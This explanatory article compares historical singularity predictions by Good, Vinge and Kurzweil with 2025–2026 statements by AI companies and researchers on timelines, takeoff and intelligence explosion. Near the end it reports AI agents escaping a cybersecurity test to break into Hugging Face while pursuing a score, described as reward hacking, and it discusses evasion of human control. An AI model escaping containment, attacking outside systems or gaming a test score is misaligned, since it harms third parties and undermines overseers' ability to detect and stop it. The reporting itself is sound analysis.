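# How AI researchers' forecasts relate to popular singularity predictions

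## What singularity predictions claim

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, changes faster than people can follow or foresee. Writers use the word for different events. Its entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives meanings that range from a period of rapid change to the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence. The best-known forecaster of a singularity is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works at Google. Popular accounts usually repeat his predictions of human-level AI by 2029 and a merger of human and machine intelligence around 2045.

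Popular singularity predictions tend to combine the question of when machines will reach human-level intelligence with the question of how fast they will improve after that. A researcher can agree with Kurzweil about when machines will reach that level but expect them to improve much faster or much more slowly afterward than he predicts.

### The predictions and their dates

The idea that machines might improve themselves comes into this literature mainly through the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and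 concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. That counts against Good as a forecaster, but not against his argument, which, sound or not, doesn't depend on the year. The argument starts with a machine far more intelligent than the cleverest person, so one that only equalled people would not qualify. It also doesn't specify how long the intelligence explosion would take.

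Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave this kind of event the name "the Singularity." He acknowledged an earlier use of the word, quoting the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge added that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential.

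In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making similar promises for decades, so he gave a specific range of dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

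Vinge listed four ways in which it might happen:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, become a superhuman intelligence.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists improve the human brain.

He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building AI from nothing, so his prediction could come true without human-level AI. He was much less cautious about speed than about dates. He expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or even a day or two, afterward.

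Vinge also described how he could be wrong. Some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed. If so, the brain might have been as much as ten billion times more powerful than the hardware of the early 1990s. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, leaving the world with some very powerful machines but no runaway improvement.

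Kurzweil starts from a trend, whereas Good and Vinge start from a machine or a mind. He claims that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its effects so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He wrote that growth rates would stay finite but would look almost vertical to people without enhanced brains.

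He also estimated that if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure comes roughly from counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. Averaging the rate smoothly over each decade gives about 15,000. In both calculations, nearly all the progress falls in the last few decades of the century, and the total depends on the doubling continuing throughout.

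Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2029, as he recounts in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), and he repeated the prediction in 2005. To pass the test, a machine must converse by text so well that people cannot tell it from a human being. Descriptions of the 2029 milestone have changed over time. MIT Libraries (2011), summarising the 2005 book, gave 2029 as the year for reverse engineering the human brain. In the Science Friday radio interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil said he had predicted both a machine passing the Turing test and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he explained as a computer that can do basically anything a human can do.

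These are three different achievements. Engineers might build a machine that converses perfectly without learning how a brain works, and a convincing conversation is weaker evidence of ability than a year of competent work. Kurzweil would reply that a proper Turing test is very demanding. He has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he describes as much harder than other versions. He also points out that a machine able to pass would have to hide some of its abilities, since instant answers to every mathematical problem would give it away. On his account, then, an AI that could pass the test would already far surpass the best humans in most fields.

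Kurzweil's 2045 date is for the Singularity, by which he means the merger of human minds with computers. He expects that in the 2030s people will begin to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The artificial part of a person's mind would soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 people would have extended their minds many millions of times over. In June 2024 he told Science Friday that he was sticking with 2045. He also kept 2029 as his date for a computer passing the Turing test, though he said it would probably happen sooner.

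That leaves sixteen years between the two dates, and the gap is a bit odd. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI, examined the reasoning in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, and found it unclear why the events he predicted for the early 2030s would not already cause a profound transformation. Part of the answer is probably his definition. If the Singularity is a merger, then machines that outperform everybody are not enough to bring it about, and the world could change beyond recognition years before the event that carries the name. (He worked out both dates from the falling price of computation.)

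Kurzweil, Good and Vinge describe different events, so one prediction could come true without the others. If a company built a machine in 2029 that could do whatever an ordinary person can do, and no more, Kurzweil's prediction would come true in the form he gave it on the radio, but neither Good's ultraintelligent machine nor Vinge's superhuman intelligence would exist yet. If instead surgeons in 2028 gave a few volunteers implants that made them far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, Vinge's event would have happened within the period he predicted, but Good's machine would not exist and no computer would have passed Kurzweil's test.

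### Three schools of thought

People mixed these ideas together anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported, complained about this "Singularity paste" and separated it into three schools (Yudkowsky, 2007). He distinguished each school's modest core claim from its much bolder strong claim.

He called Kurzweil's school accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so people expect too little when they assume the future will bring about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that progress also follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive.

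The core claim of Vinge's school, known as the event horizon, is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that once something smarter takes over that work, the future will become far stranger than most science fiction. The strong version claims that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky used a chess program to explain why. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, would move next would have to play at Deep Blue's level, and by the same reasoning nobody can foresee the choices of a mind much better than their own. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, a discussion post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Vinge's 1993 essay never mentions event horizons.

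Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the third school, the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led to 0.9 others, a single improvement would produce about ten in all and the process would die away. At 1.1, each round would be a tenth larger than the last, and the growth would continue until something outside the loop stopped it. Yudkowsky expected the loop to create minds vastly more powerful than human ones before physical limits intervened.

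Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. He gave the example of a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors that has made computers more powerful, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the strong event horizon is right, this forecast is impossible because it requires outguessing a superior mind. If the strong intelligence explosion is right, the curve is wrong because minds running at the speed of transistors would advance technology much faster than human engineers did. These two strong claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky didn't spell out how. Anyone who predicts a rapid climb to superintelligence is predicting events in a period that can't be predicted if the strong event horizon is right.

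This is a difficulty for Kurzweil, who extends his curves in this way. In 2005 he wrote that by the end of the century the nonbiological part of human intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. But his views don't fit entirely within one school. In 2024 he wrote that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like after the Singularity, which is close to Vinge's core claim. He also expects AI to improve itself during the 2030s, which is close to Good's. Unlike Vinge, who expected the human era to end, Kurzweil thinks people will enhance their own minds quickly enough to keep up.

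The schools also differ in what evidence would count against them. If computing prices stopped falling for a long time, that would directly weaken Kurzweil's forecast but not Good's argument, which requires one sufficiently capable machine and does not depend on any particular trend leading up to it.

### Arrival and takeoff

Researchers now mostly discuss these matters without the word "singularity". They use "timeline" to mean a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. The level matters because forecasters choose different ones. AGI generally means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though forecasters may differ on whether it must match a typical adult or a leading professional. High-level machine intelligence, the milestone in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, is harder to reach because it requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply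 than human workers. A machine that did an accountant's job perfectly at a hundred times an accountant's salary could count towards AGI, but it would not meet the survey's definition.

Takeoff speed can mean how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, or how quickly the effects of AI spread through the world. These speeds can differ. A laboratory might produce a vastly superhuman system within months, while hospitals, factories and governments take decades to reorganise around it.

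People who expect a fast takeoff usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems. This ranges from an AI system writing the code while people choose the research questions and check the results, to AI systems running the whole process while people only watch. It could lead to an intelligence explosion, which need not involve endless growth. For Muehlhauser (2012), an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans.

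The table lists four hypothetical forecasters. "Takeoff" here has the first meaning, the time AI takes to get from human level to far beyond it. The years are only illustrative.

| Forecaster's view | Human-level AI arrives | Length of takeoff | AI is far beyond human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival, fast takeoff | 2029 | 1 year | 2030 |
| Early arrival, slow takeoff | 2029 | 30 years | 2059 |
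| Late arrival, fast takeoff | 2044 | 1 year | 2045 |
| Late arrival, slow takeoff | 2044 | 30 years | 2074 |

Both forecasters who expect early arrival agree with Kurzweil's first date, 2029, but their dates for what follows are 29 years apart, and neither matches his second date, 2045. The only forecaster in the table who matches 2045 expects arrival in 2044, fifteen years later than Kurzweil does, followed by a fast takeoff. Agreement with one of Kurzweil's dates is therefore a poor guide to agreement with the other.

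Kurzweil's Singularity, which he predicts for 2045, requires advanced AI as well as brain interfaces that work and that people are willing to use. An AI forecast with the same date is therefore a different prediction. Someone could expect superintelligent machines by 2030 and still think it quite unlikely that anyone will have connected their neocortex to the cloud by 2045.

Evidence about the timing of arrival includes public statements by AI organisations, extrapolations of computing power, surveys of researchers, panels of forecasters and measurements of what current systems can do. Researchers studying the speed of takeoff rely more on arguments from the history of technology, mathematical models of AI improving AI, studies of how much research AI systems already do inside AI laboratories, and economic data.

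## What AI organisations have said about the singularity

A public statement about the singularity is much stronger evidence of what the speaker believes, or wants investors and governments to believe, than it is about the machines. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at Wits University in Johannesburg, told the South African technology news site TechCentral that much of the relevant evidence will at first be held by the AI companies, so outsiders partly depend on what those companies disclose.

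### The institute that gave up the name

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, kept "Singularity" in its name for twelve years. Kurzweil helped start its yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006, and sat on the institute's board for a few years. But Yudkowsky had placed himself in a different school of thought from Kurzweil, and he doubted that smooth curves could predict when AI would arrive.

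In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit and its own name to Singularity University, a training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The name change was part of a sale, and it ended the confusion between two organisations with almost the same name. The institute may also have wanted to drop the word "singularity" because it found the word embarrassing.

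In an FAQ last updated in September 2016, MIRI called itself "relatively agnostic" about when full AI would arrive, because experts and non-experts alike had a poor record of predicting it. In a survey, leading AI researchers had given a 10% chance that by 2023 a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and a 50% chance that one could by 2048. Most of MIRI's researchers roughly agreed with those dates, though they thought AI could also come well after 2080. The 2048 date was 19 years later than Kurzweil's prediction of 2029.

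MIRI was much bolder about speed than the surveyed researchers. It expected machines to pass people "relatively quickly" once they came close, while the researchers put only a 10% chance on superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. MIRI also thought progress would probably speed up as general AI approached, so anyone who waited for clear signs might see them too late to begin work on safety. Kurzweil's method, by contrast, depends on the signs being visible decades ahead in the falling price of computation.

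In February 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, met at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term future of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then the society's president, had convened it. According to its summary, the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Members wanted more research into how to understand and check the behaviour of complex AI systems. They met three years before neural networks began to win the field's big contests, so the summary records expert opinion from a time when AI could do far less.

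Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took the idea of a singularity seriously but avoided the word. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he explained that people had used "singularity" in too many different senses and that it had picked up almost religious connotations of technological utopia. Most of these meanings and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he wrote about an "intelligence explosion" instead.

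### Powerful AI by early 2027

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote about "powerful AI" and rejected the Singularity, by which he meant the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, solving every problem almost at once.

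Amodei's reasons are mostly about things that intelligence can't speed up. Cells divide and animals age at their own pace, so experiments on them take a certain time. Some sciences lack data that can only come from equipment such as particle accelerators, not from more thinking. Some systems are so chaotic that even a far more capable mind could predict them only a little further ahead than people can. Laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance also slow progress, and physics sets limits of its own. Amodei thought that a capable enough system would eventually get around some of these obstacles, for instance by inventing better experiments. He also rejected the opposite view, that scarce data and slow institutions leave AI with almost nothing to add.

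Amodei rejects the idea of an overnight transformation, but he still thinks change could be fast. He guessed that once powerful AI exists, biology and medicine could make fifty to a hundred years of progress in five to ten. On that guess, if powerful AI arrived in 2027, medicine would make that progress by 2037 at the latest, eight years before Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

Anthropic made its forecast official in March 2025, when it told the White House's science office that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that, as far as he knew, no other AI company had an official forecast of this kind.

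Amodei describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and able to work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarised this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic was therefore predicting something much harder to achieve than Kurzweil's 2029 milestone, and expected it about two years earlier.

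Greenblatt thought the forecast too vague to check, so he wrote down what such a system ought to be able to do:

- carry out all, or virtually all, of AI research and development (R&D) without human help
- do the same for the remote part of scientific research at any single company or laboratory, in most of the relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

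If AI systems at the start of July 2027 obviously can't do any of these, the forecast has failed. Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance. (He is no sceptic about the technology. He thinks AI of at least that level is more likely than not within ten years.)

Greenblatt also wanted an earlier answer, so he worked backwards from March 2027, compressing the schedule of *AI 2027*, a scenario by other forecasters, to 60% of its length. On the resulting timeline, AI systems in September 2026 would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a decent engineer many months, and research engineers would be working about five times faster. By December, AI would have fully automated research engineering. Redwood Research published this timeline as Greenblatt's guess at what Anthropic must believe, and Anthropic never endorsed it.

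AI systems seem to have missed the September 2026 milestone. That month, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) wrote that the best systems could do R&D tasks that take human experts hours to days. They also mentioned tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long projects by mid-2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote the paper.

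Amodei's forecast about code is easier to check. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025, and Greenblatt judged that this had not happened. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of the code approved at Anthropic in May 2026, so the forecast was late by months rather than decades.

Greenblatt's own projection has also needed some adjustment. He based it on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, of the longest tasks that models complete half the time, with length measured by how long skilled humans take. The trend pointed to about 16 hours by the end of 2026, but The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* already gave a figure of roughly twelve hours in May. Progress was ahead of his trend, but not by nearly enough to make Anthropic's date plausible.

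### The declarations of 2026

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. But he thought the singularity would happen gradually, with each new wonder soon becoming routine. He called the help that AI already gave its developers a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and made clear that no AI system was yet rewriting itself without people. He predicted that systems that find new insights would arrive in 2026 and, less confidently, that robots that do tasks in the real world would arrive in 2027.

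His 2026 prediction looks accurate. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on mathematical problems that had been open for at least a decade. A proof-checking program had verified the results, but outside experts had not yet assessed them when TechCentral reported the news.

Altman dropped the earlier qualifications on an episode of the *Relentless* podcast released on 25 July 2026, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." In *AI singularity explained*, Shivam interpreted this as a claim about the word "singularity" rather than about any new capability, and contrasted it with the essay's narrower wording.

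Altman's essay is hard to refute if it describes a singularity that arrives bit by bit, because there is no threshold to miss. If he now means Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, his own schedule counts against him. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this point when a reporter asked whether the singularity had arrived, answering, "No, and nor does Altman." A month earlier, Altman had given March 2028 as the date by which AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research.

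Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, had already said in January that "we have entered the singularity", as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Welcome to the singularity*. He posted the claim again on X three days before Altman's interview appeared. Later he gave a reason, which Axios quotes: "AI is already superhuman at many things." This is useless as a test of whether the singularity has begun. In 2016, MIRI listed calculation, chess, searching large databanks and detecting underwater mines as tasks at which machines already beat people. By Musk's standard, the singularity started decades ago and nothing could now refute his claim.

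Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful. He said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and described current progress with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as a dress rehearsal. Shivam dates the remark to 20 May, after Google's developer conference, while Kahn places it on a Stanford University podcast, so Hassabis may have used the phrase more than once. Neither reports a definition of the singularity. His remark implies that the singularity is still ahead, but not how far off it is. A long stall in AI progress would count against the claim, but Hassabis didn't specify how long the stall would have to be.

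Clark made the fullest case in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, where he said that convincing evidence had appeared that year that the singularity had begun. Unlike Musk and Altman, he also defined the term. In *Import AI 480*, an issue of his newsletter, he defined the singularity as the period in which science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. This definition is related to Vinge's idea, and Clark quoted Vinge in the lecture. It does not require a machine that builds its own successor.

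His best evidence fits the definition well. Physicists around the world had compiled fifty unpublished theoretical physics problems for a test called TheoPhysEval. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties per cent, and its responses repeatedly described some of the official answers as wrong. When the organisers went back to the experts, several found subtle errors in their own calculations. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

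In the same speech that announced the singularity, Clark argued that ideas have become harder to find, so countries have needed ever more researchers to sustain the same pace of growth. He took almost forty years to acquire the experience to give his speech, and there is only one of him, whereas a company with enough chips can create any number of AI researchers at once. He asked what would happen if the world's roughly ten million scientists directed a billion virtual ones. He acknowledged that this would not be enough, because a large number of proposed drugs is of little use if laboratories can test only a few. He told the policymakers to build laboratories and speed up the route from discovery to clinic. Amodei described the same limits.

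Clark's version can be tested. If experts began to absorb AI-made results about as fast as the systems produce them, his singularity would not have begun, or would have ended. So far, the evidence from mathematics seems to support him. In October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, and Kahn reports that mathematicians expect to need months, perhaps years, to work through them. In *Import AI 482*, Clark suggested that people may spend tens or hundreds of times longer understanding such papers than the machines spent writing them.

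This definition has two problems. First, experts could already take years to understand one person's work. Mathematicians took about three years to verify Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Second, it is unclear who "we humans" are. No single person has been able to follow all of science for a very long time, so if the definition is about individuals, the singularity has already happened. It has to be about whole fields of experts falling behind, and Clark's examples come mostly from mathematics and theoretical physics, where a machine can work without waiting for laboratory experiments.

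A Reuters account, which appears in Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), gave Clark's claim a different meaning, describing the singularity as AI development outpacing human control. Clark's definition is about understanding, and he thought people still had the technology under control, according to *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić"*, by the Polish broadcaster TVN24. TVN24 also noted that the media expected Anthropic to go public in November at a valuation of up to two trillion dollars. That doesn't make Clark insincere, but as a co-founder he could benefit if people believe his company's product will change everything.

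Clark said full recursive self-improvement was still to come. In May he had put the chance of an AI system training a more powerful successor, with no human involved, at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, The Decoder reports. By October he thought 2027 more likely than 2028. His May figure for 2027 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by the same date. Greenblatt reads "powerful AI" as AI that can do all of AI research by itself. If so, powerful AI could hardly be more likely than full self-improvement by that date, and 30% is low for something Anthropic "expects".

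The lecture also included a 2030 scenario from one of Anthropic's internal models, in which US output reaches $44 trillion, up from just over $30 trillion today. This is roughly 10% growth a year for four years. The scenario assumes that AI systems can do a broad range of tasks alone and that businesses adopt them quickly, so a lower figure in 2030 would not by itself show that Clark was wrong about 2026.

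### The replies

Many people who responded to Altman and Musk used the older meaning of "singularity". "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," said Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. For him, as for Russell, AI must drive its own improvement. Rosman agreed, as did Steven Boykey Sidley, a South African investment adviser whom TechCentral interviewed alongside him. Sidley said that Claude would design and write its next version, with only marginal human oversight, and that the singularity had therefore started. Rosman did not accept that conclusion. TechCentral pointed out that designing a product's successor takes much more than writing most of its code, because it also requires choices about architecture, training data and evaluation. Axios noted in August that people still choose the research goals, validate the results and maintain the computing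 infrastructure.

Bostrom was less sure that anybody could tell. He compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the event horizon without noticing and can never return. If he's right, the fact that life feels normal isn't evidence either way about whether the singularity has begun. He said current systems show the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but lack continual learning, the ability to keep what they learn on the job. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing work with one of these systems to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". A sceptic could therefore watch for an AI that learns continually, which would remove Bostrom's stated reason for doubt.

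Writing before Clark's lecture, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant. He tried several definitions himself and found that none fitted. He argued that the age of abundance Musk promises has not come, that employers who boast of replacing staff with AI keep quietly hiring people again, and that technology has not escaped control, since we can "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to". Marcus doubts that there will ever be a single moment that our descendants call the singularity, and he is confident that it won't fall in this decade. Kurzweil also places the singularity after this decade, in 2045.

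The point about control is the weakest. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't work out that the attacker was its own agent until days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. People can switch off a system only if they know it's doing something wrong. James Barrat, an author who has warned about AI for years, took the break-in as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". He was the only commentator among those whose answers Shivam collected to side with Altman. But the agents were pursuing a score in a test that people had set them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge called this reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to get a score, rather than a machine choosing its own goals. The incident is good evidence of poor containment, but very little can be learned from it about whether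 AI is improving itself.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney rejected the comparison between human and machine intelligence that these predictions rely on. They argued that AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do, so asking which is more intelligent makes no sense. This is a problem for any forecast of when AI will "match" people. It is less of a problem for Greenblatt's test and Good's loop, since a system with very uneven skills might still be able to do AI research.

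Jensen Huang's position is unusual among AI leaders. He runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies depend on, and in March he said that AGI had effectively been achieved. Yet he has dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up", according to The Week. The two remarks are compatible because Huang thinks human-level AI has arrived, by some standard of his own, but doesn't accept that the singularity or conscious AI must follow.

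### The joint paper of September 2026

Researchers at AI laboratories have made more conditional statements about the singularity than their chief executives. Within two weeks of Altman's interview, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia asked governments to prepare ways to slow frontier AI development, for use if automated AI research starts to compound faster than institutions can keep up.

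Chan and colleagues worked out that "if" in detail. Their paper has 22 authors, and the list is part of its interest. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI signed it alongside Clark. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, and Horvitz, who had convened the sceptical AAAI panel seventeen years earlier. (The panel's summary gave the opinion of a group, so one can't tell how far Horvitz himself has moved.)

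They use Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI speeds up AI progress so much that advances which would have taken years take months or less. This is easier to measure than what Good had in mind. It doesn't require people to merge with computers, and it can start before any machine is smarter than the smartest person. They focus on an explosion driven by software alone, because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips take years to make.

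In this version of the feedback loop, better AI systems effectively give a company more and faster researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level with running costs similar to today's, one leading company's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

They also describe what could slow the loop down. Returns may diminish, so that each advance takes more research than the last. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may resist automation, and a single training run can take three months or more, however capable the researchers are. They have the most evidence on diminishing returns, which they measure with r, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is above 1, a fully automated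 loop speeds up. Estimates from past AI progress range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

That condition may well not hold, as the paper acknowledges. It describes the evidence on computing power as mixed and has no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs. Like Amodei, it also argues that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

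They think the productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They also think AI systems are on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it. They give no year for the explosion itself. Because Pachocki signed the paper, it is hard to treat Altman's July remark as OpenAI's research position, at least on the singularity in Good's sense. Clark signed the paper a month before Bangkok, but he can hold both views, because by singularity he means people failing to keep up with science, while the paper's threshold concerns AI research accelerating itself.

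Chan and colleagues also list what governments would need to know to settle the question. This includes the share of research contributions made by AI systems, how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI workers. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report these figures to officials and auditors, because outsiders can't observe most of them.

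| Organisation or speaker | Word used | Claim | Date given | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel (2009) | Intelligence explosion; "coming singularity" | Overall scepticism | None | None |
| MIRI (2016) | Smarter-than-human AI | Arrival uncertain; AI then passes people relatively quickly | Roughly 10% by 2023 and 50% by 2048; possibly well after 2080 | No global catastrophe halts progress |
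| Anthropic (2025) | Powerful AI | "Country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | The physical world and human institutions limit what follows |
| Altman, OpenAI (2025) | Gentle singularity; takeoff | Takeoff has started, gradually | Already under way in June 2025 | Self-improvement is only "larval" |
| Altman, OpenAI (2026) | Singularity | We are in it | July 2026 | None |
| Musk, xAI | Singularity | We have entered it | January 2026 | None |
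| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Singularity | We are in the foothills | None | Current agents are a dress rehearsal |
| Huang, Nvidia | AGI | Effectively achieved; singularity talk is "made up" | March 2026 | None |
| Clark, Anthropic | Singularity | Its early stages have begun | 2026; full self-improvement more likely in 2027 than 2028 | Benefits depend on laboratories, testing capacity and restraint |
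| Chan and colleagues | Intelligence explosion | Possible; AI has not reached the threshold | None for the explosion; mid-2028 for automating months-long projects, tentatively | r stays above 1 and no other bottleneck stops the loop |

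## Kurzweil's dates and other forecasts from computing power

Unlike most people who announced the singularity in 2026, Kurzweil explained his dates in enough detail that anyone can redo the arithmetic. He estimates how much computation a human brain does, extrapolates the falling price of computing to find when that much computation will be cheap, and argues separately that the software will be ready in time. Forecasters who reject his dates often use a version of the same method.

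### How Kurzweil gets to 2029 and 2045

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil assumed that the brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection does about 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he also extrapolated from parts of the brain that engineers had already imitated. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions a second to process images as the retina does. The whole brain is roughly 75,000 times heavier than the retina, so at the same ratio it would need about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ to avoid underestimating the requirement.

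The second input is price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, traces its growth back to the machines that processed the 1890 US census. He counts integrated circuits, the subject of Moore's law, as the fifth technology to continue the trend. Each technology improves quickly and then levels off, which pushes engineers to find a replacement, as it did in the 1950s when they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes. He thinks physical limits will stop this process only late in this century.

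In his 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, and that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. The two figures are consistent, since an 11,200-fold increase is about 13.5 doublings, which take 18 years at that rate.

Kurzweil's prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 depended on both hardware with the computing power of a human brain and suitable software. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach that power by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. He expected good software models of human intelligence later, by the mid-2020s, which left a few years before 2029.

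The 2045 date comes from comparing machines with all of humanity. AI Impacts reconstructed the steps:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will spend at least $10¹² a year on computing by then, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶.
3. All living human brains together also do about 10²⁶, which is 10¹⁶ for each of ten billion people.
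4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ on its own, so each year's new machines will be a billion times more powerful than all human brains today.

Kurzweil puts the Singularity at the fourth step because he thinks the earlier ones don't expand intelligence enough. AI Impacts also found a smaller gap in his argument, because he compares human brains with the hardware produced in one year rather than all the hardware in use. That probably makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

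A bigger problem is how fast price-performance has to grow between the first step and the last. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 takes about thirty doublings, and fitting them into about thirteen years would require one every five months. Kurzweil expected something like this in 2005 because he believed the growth rate was itself growing. But he now reports a doubling every sixteen months. At that pace, thirty doublings take forty years, and $1,000 wouldn't buy 10²⁶ calculations per second until the early 2070s.

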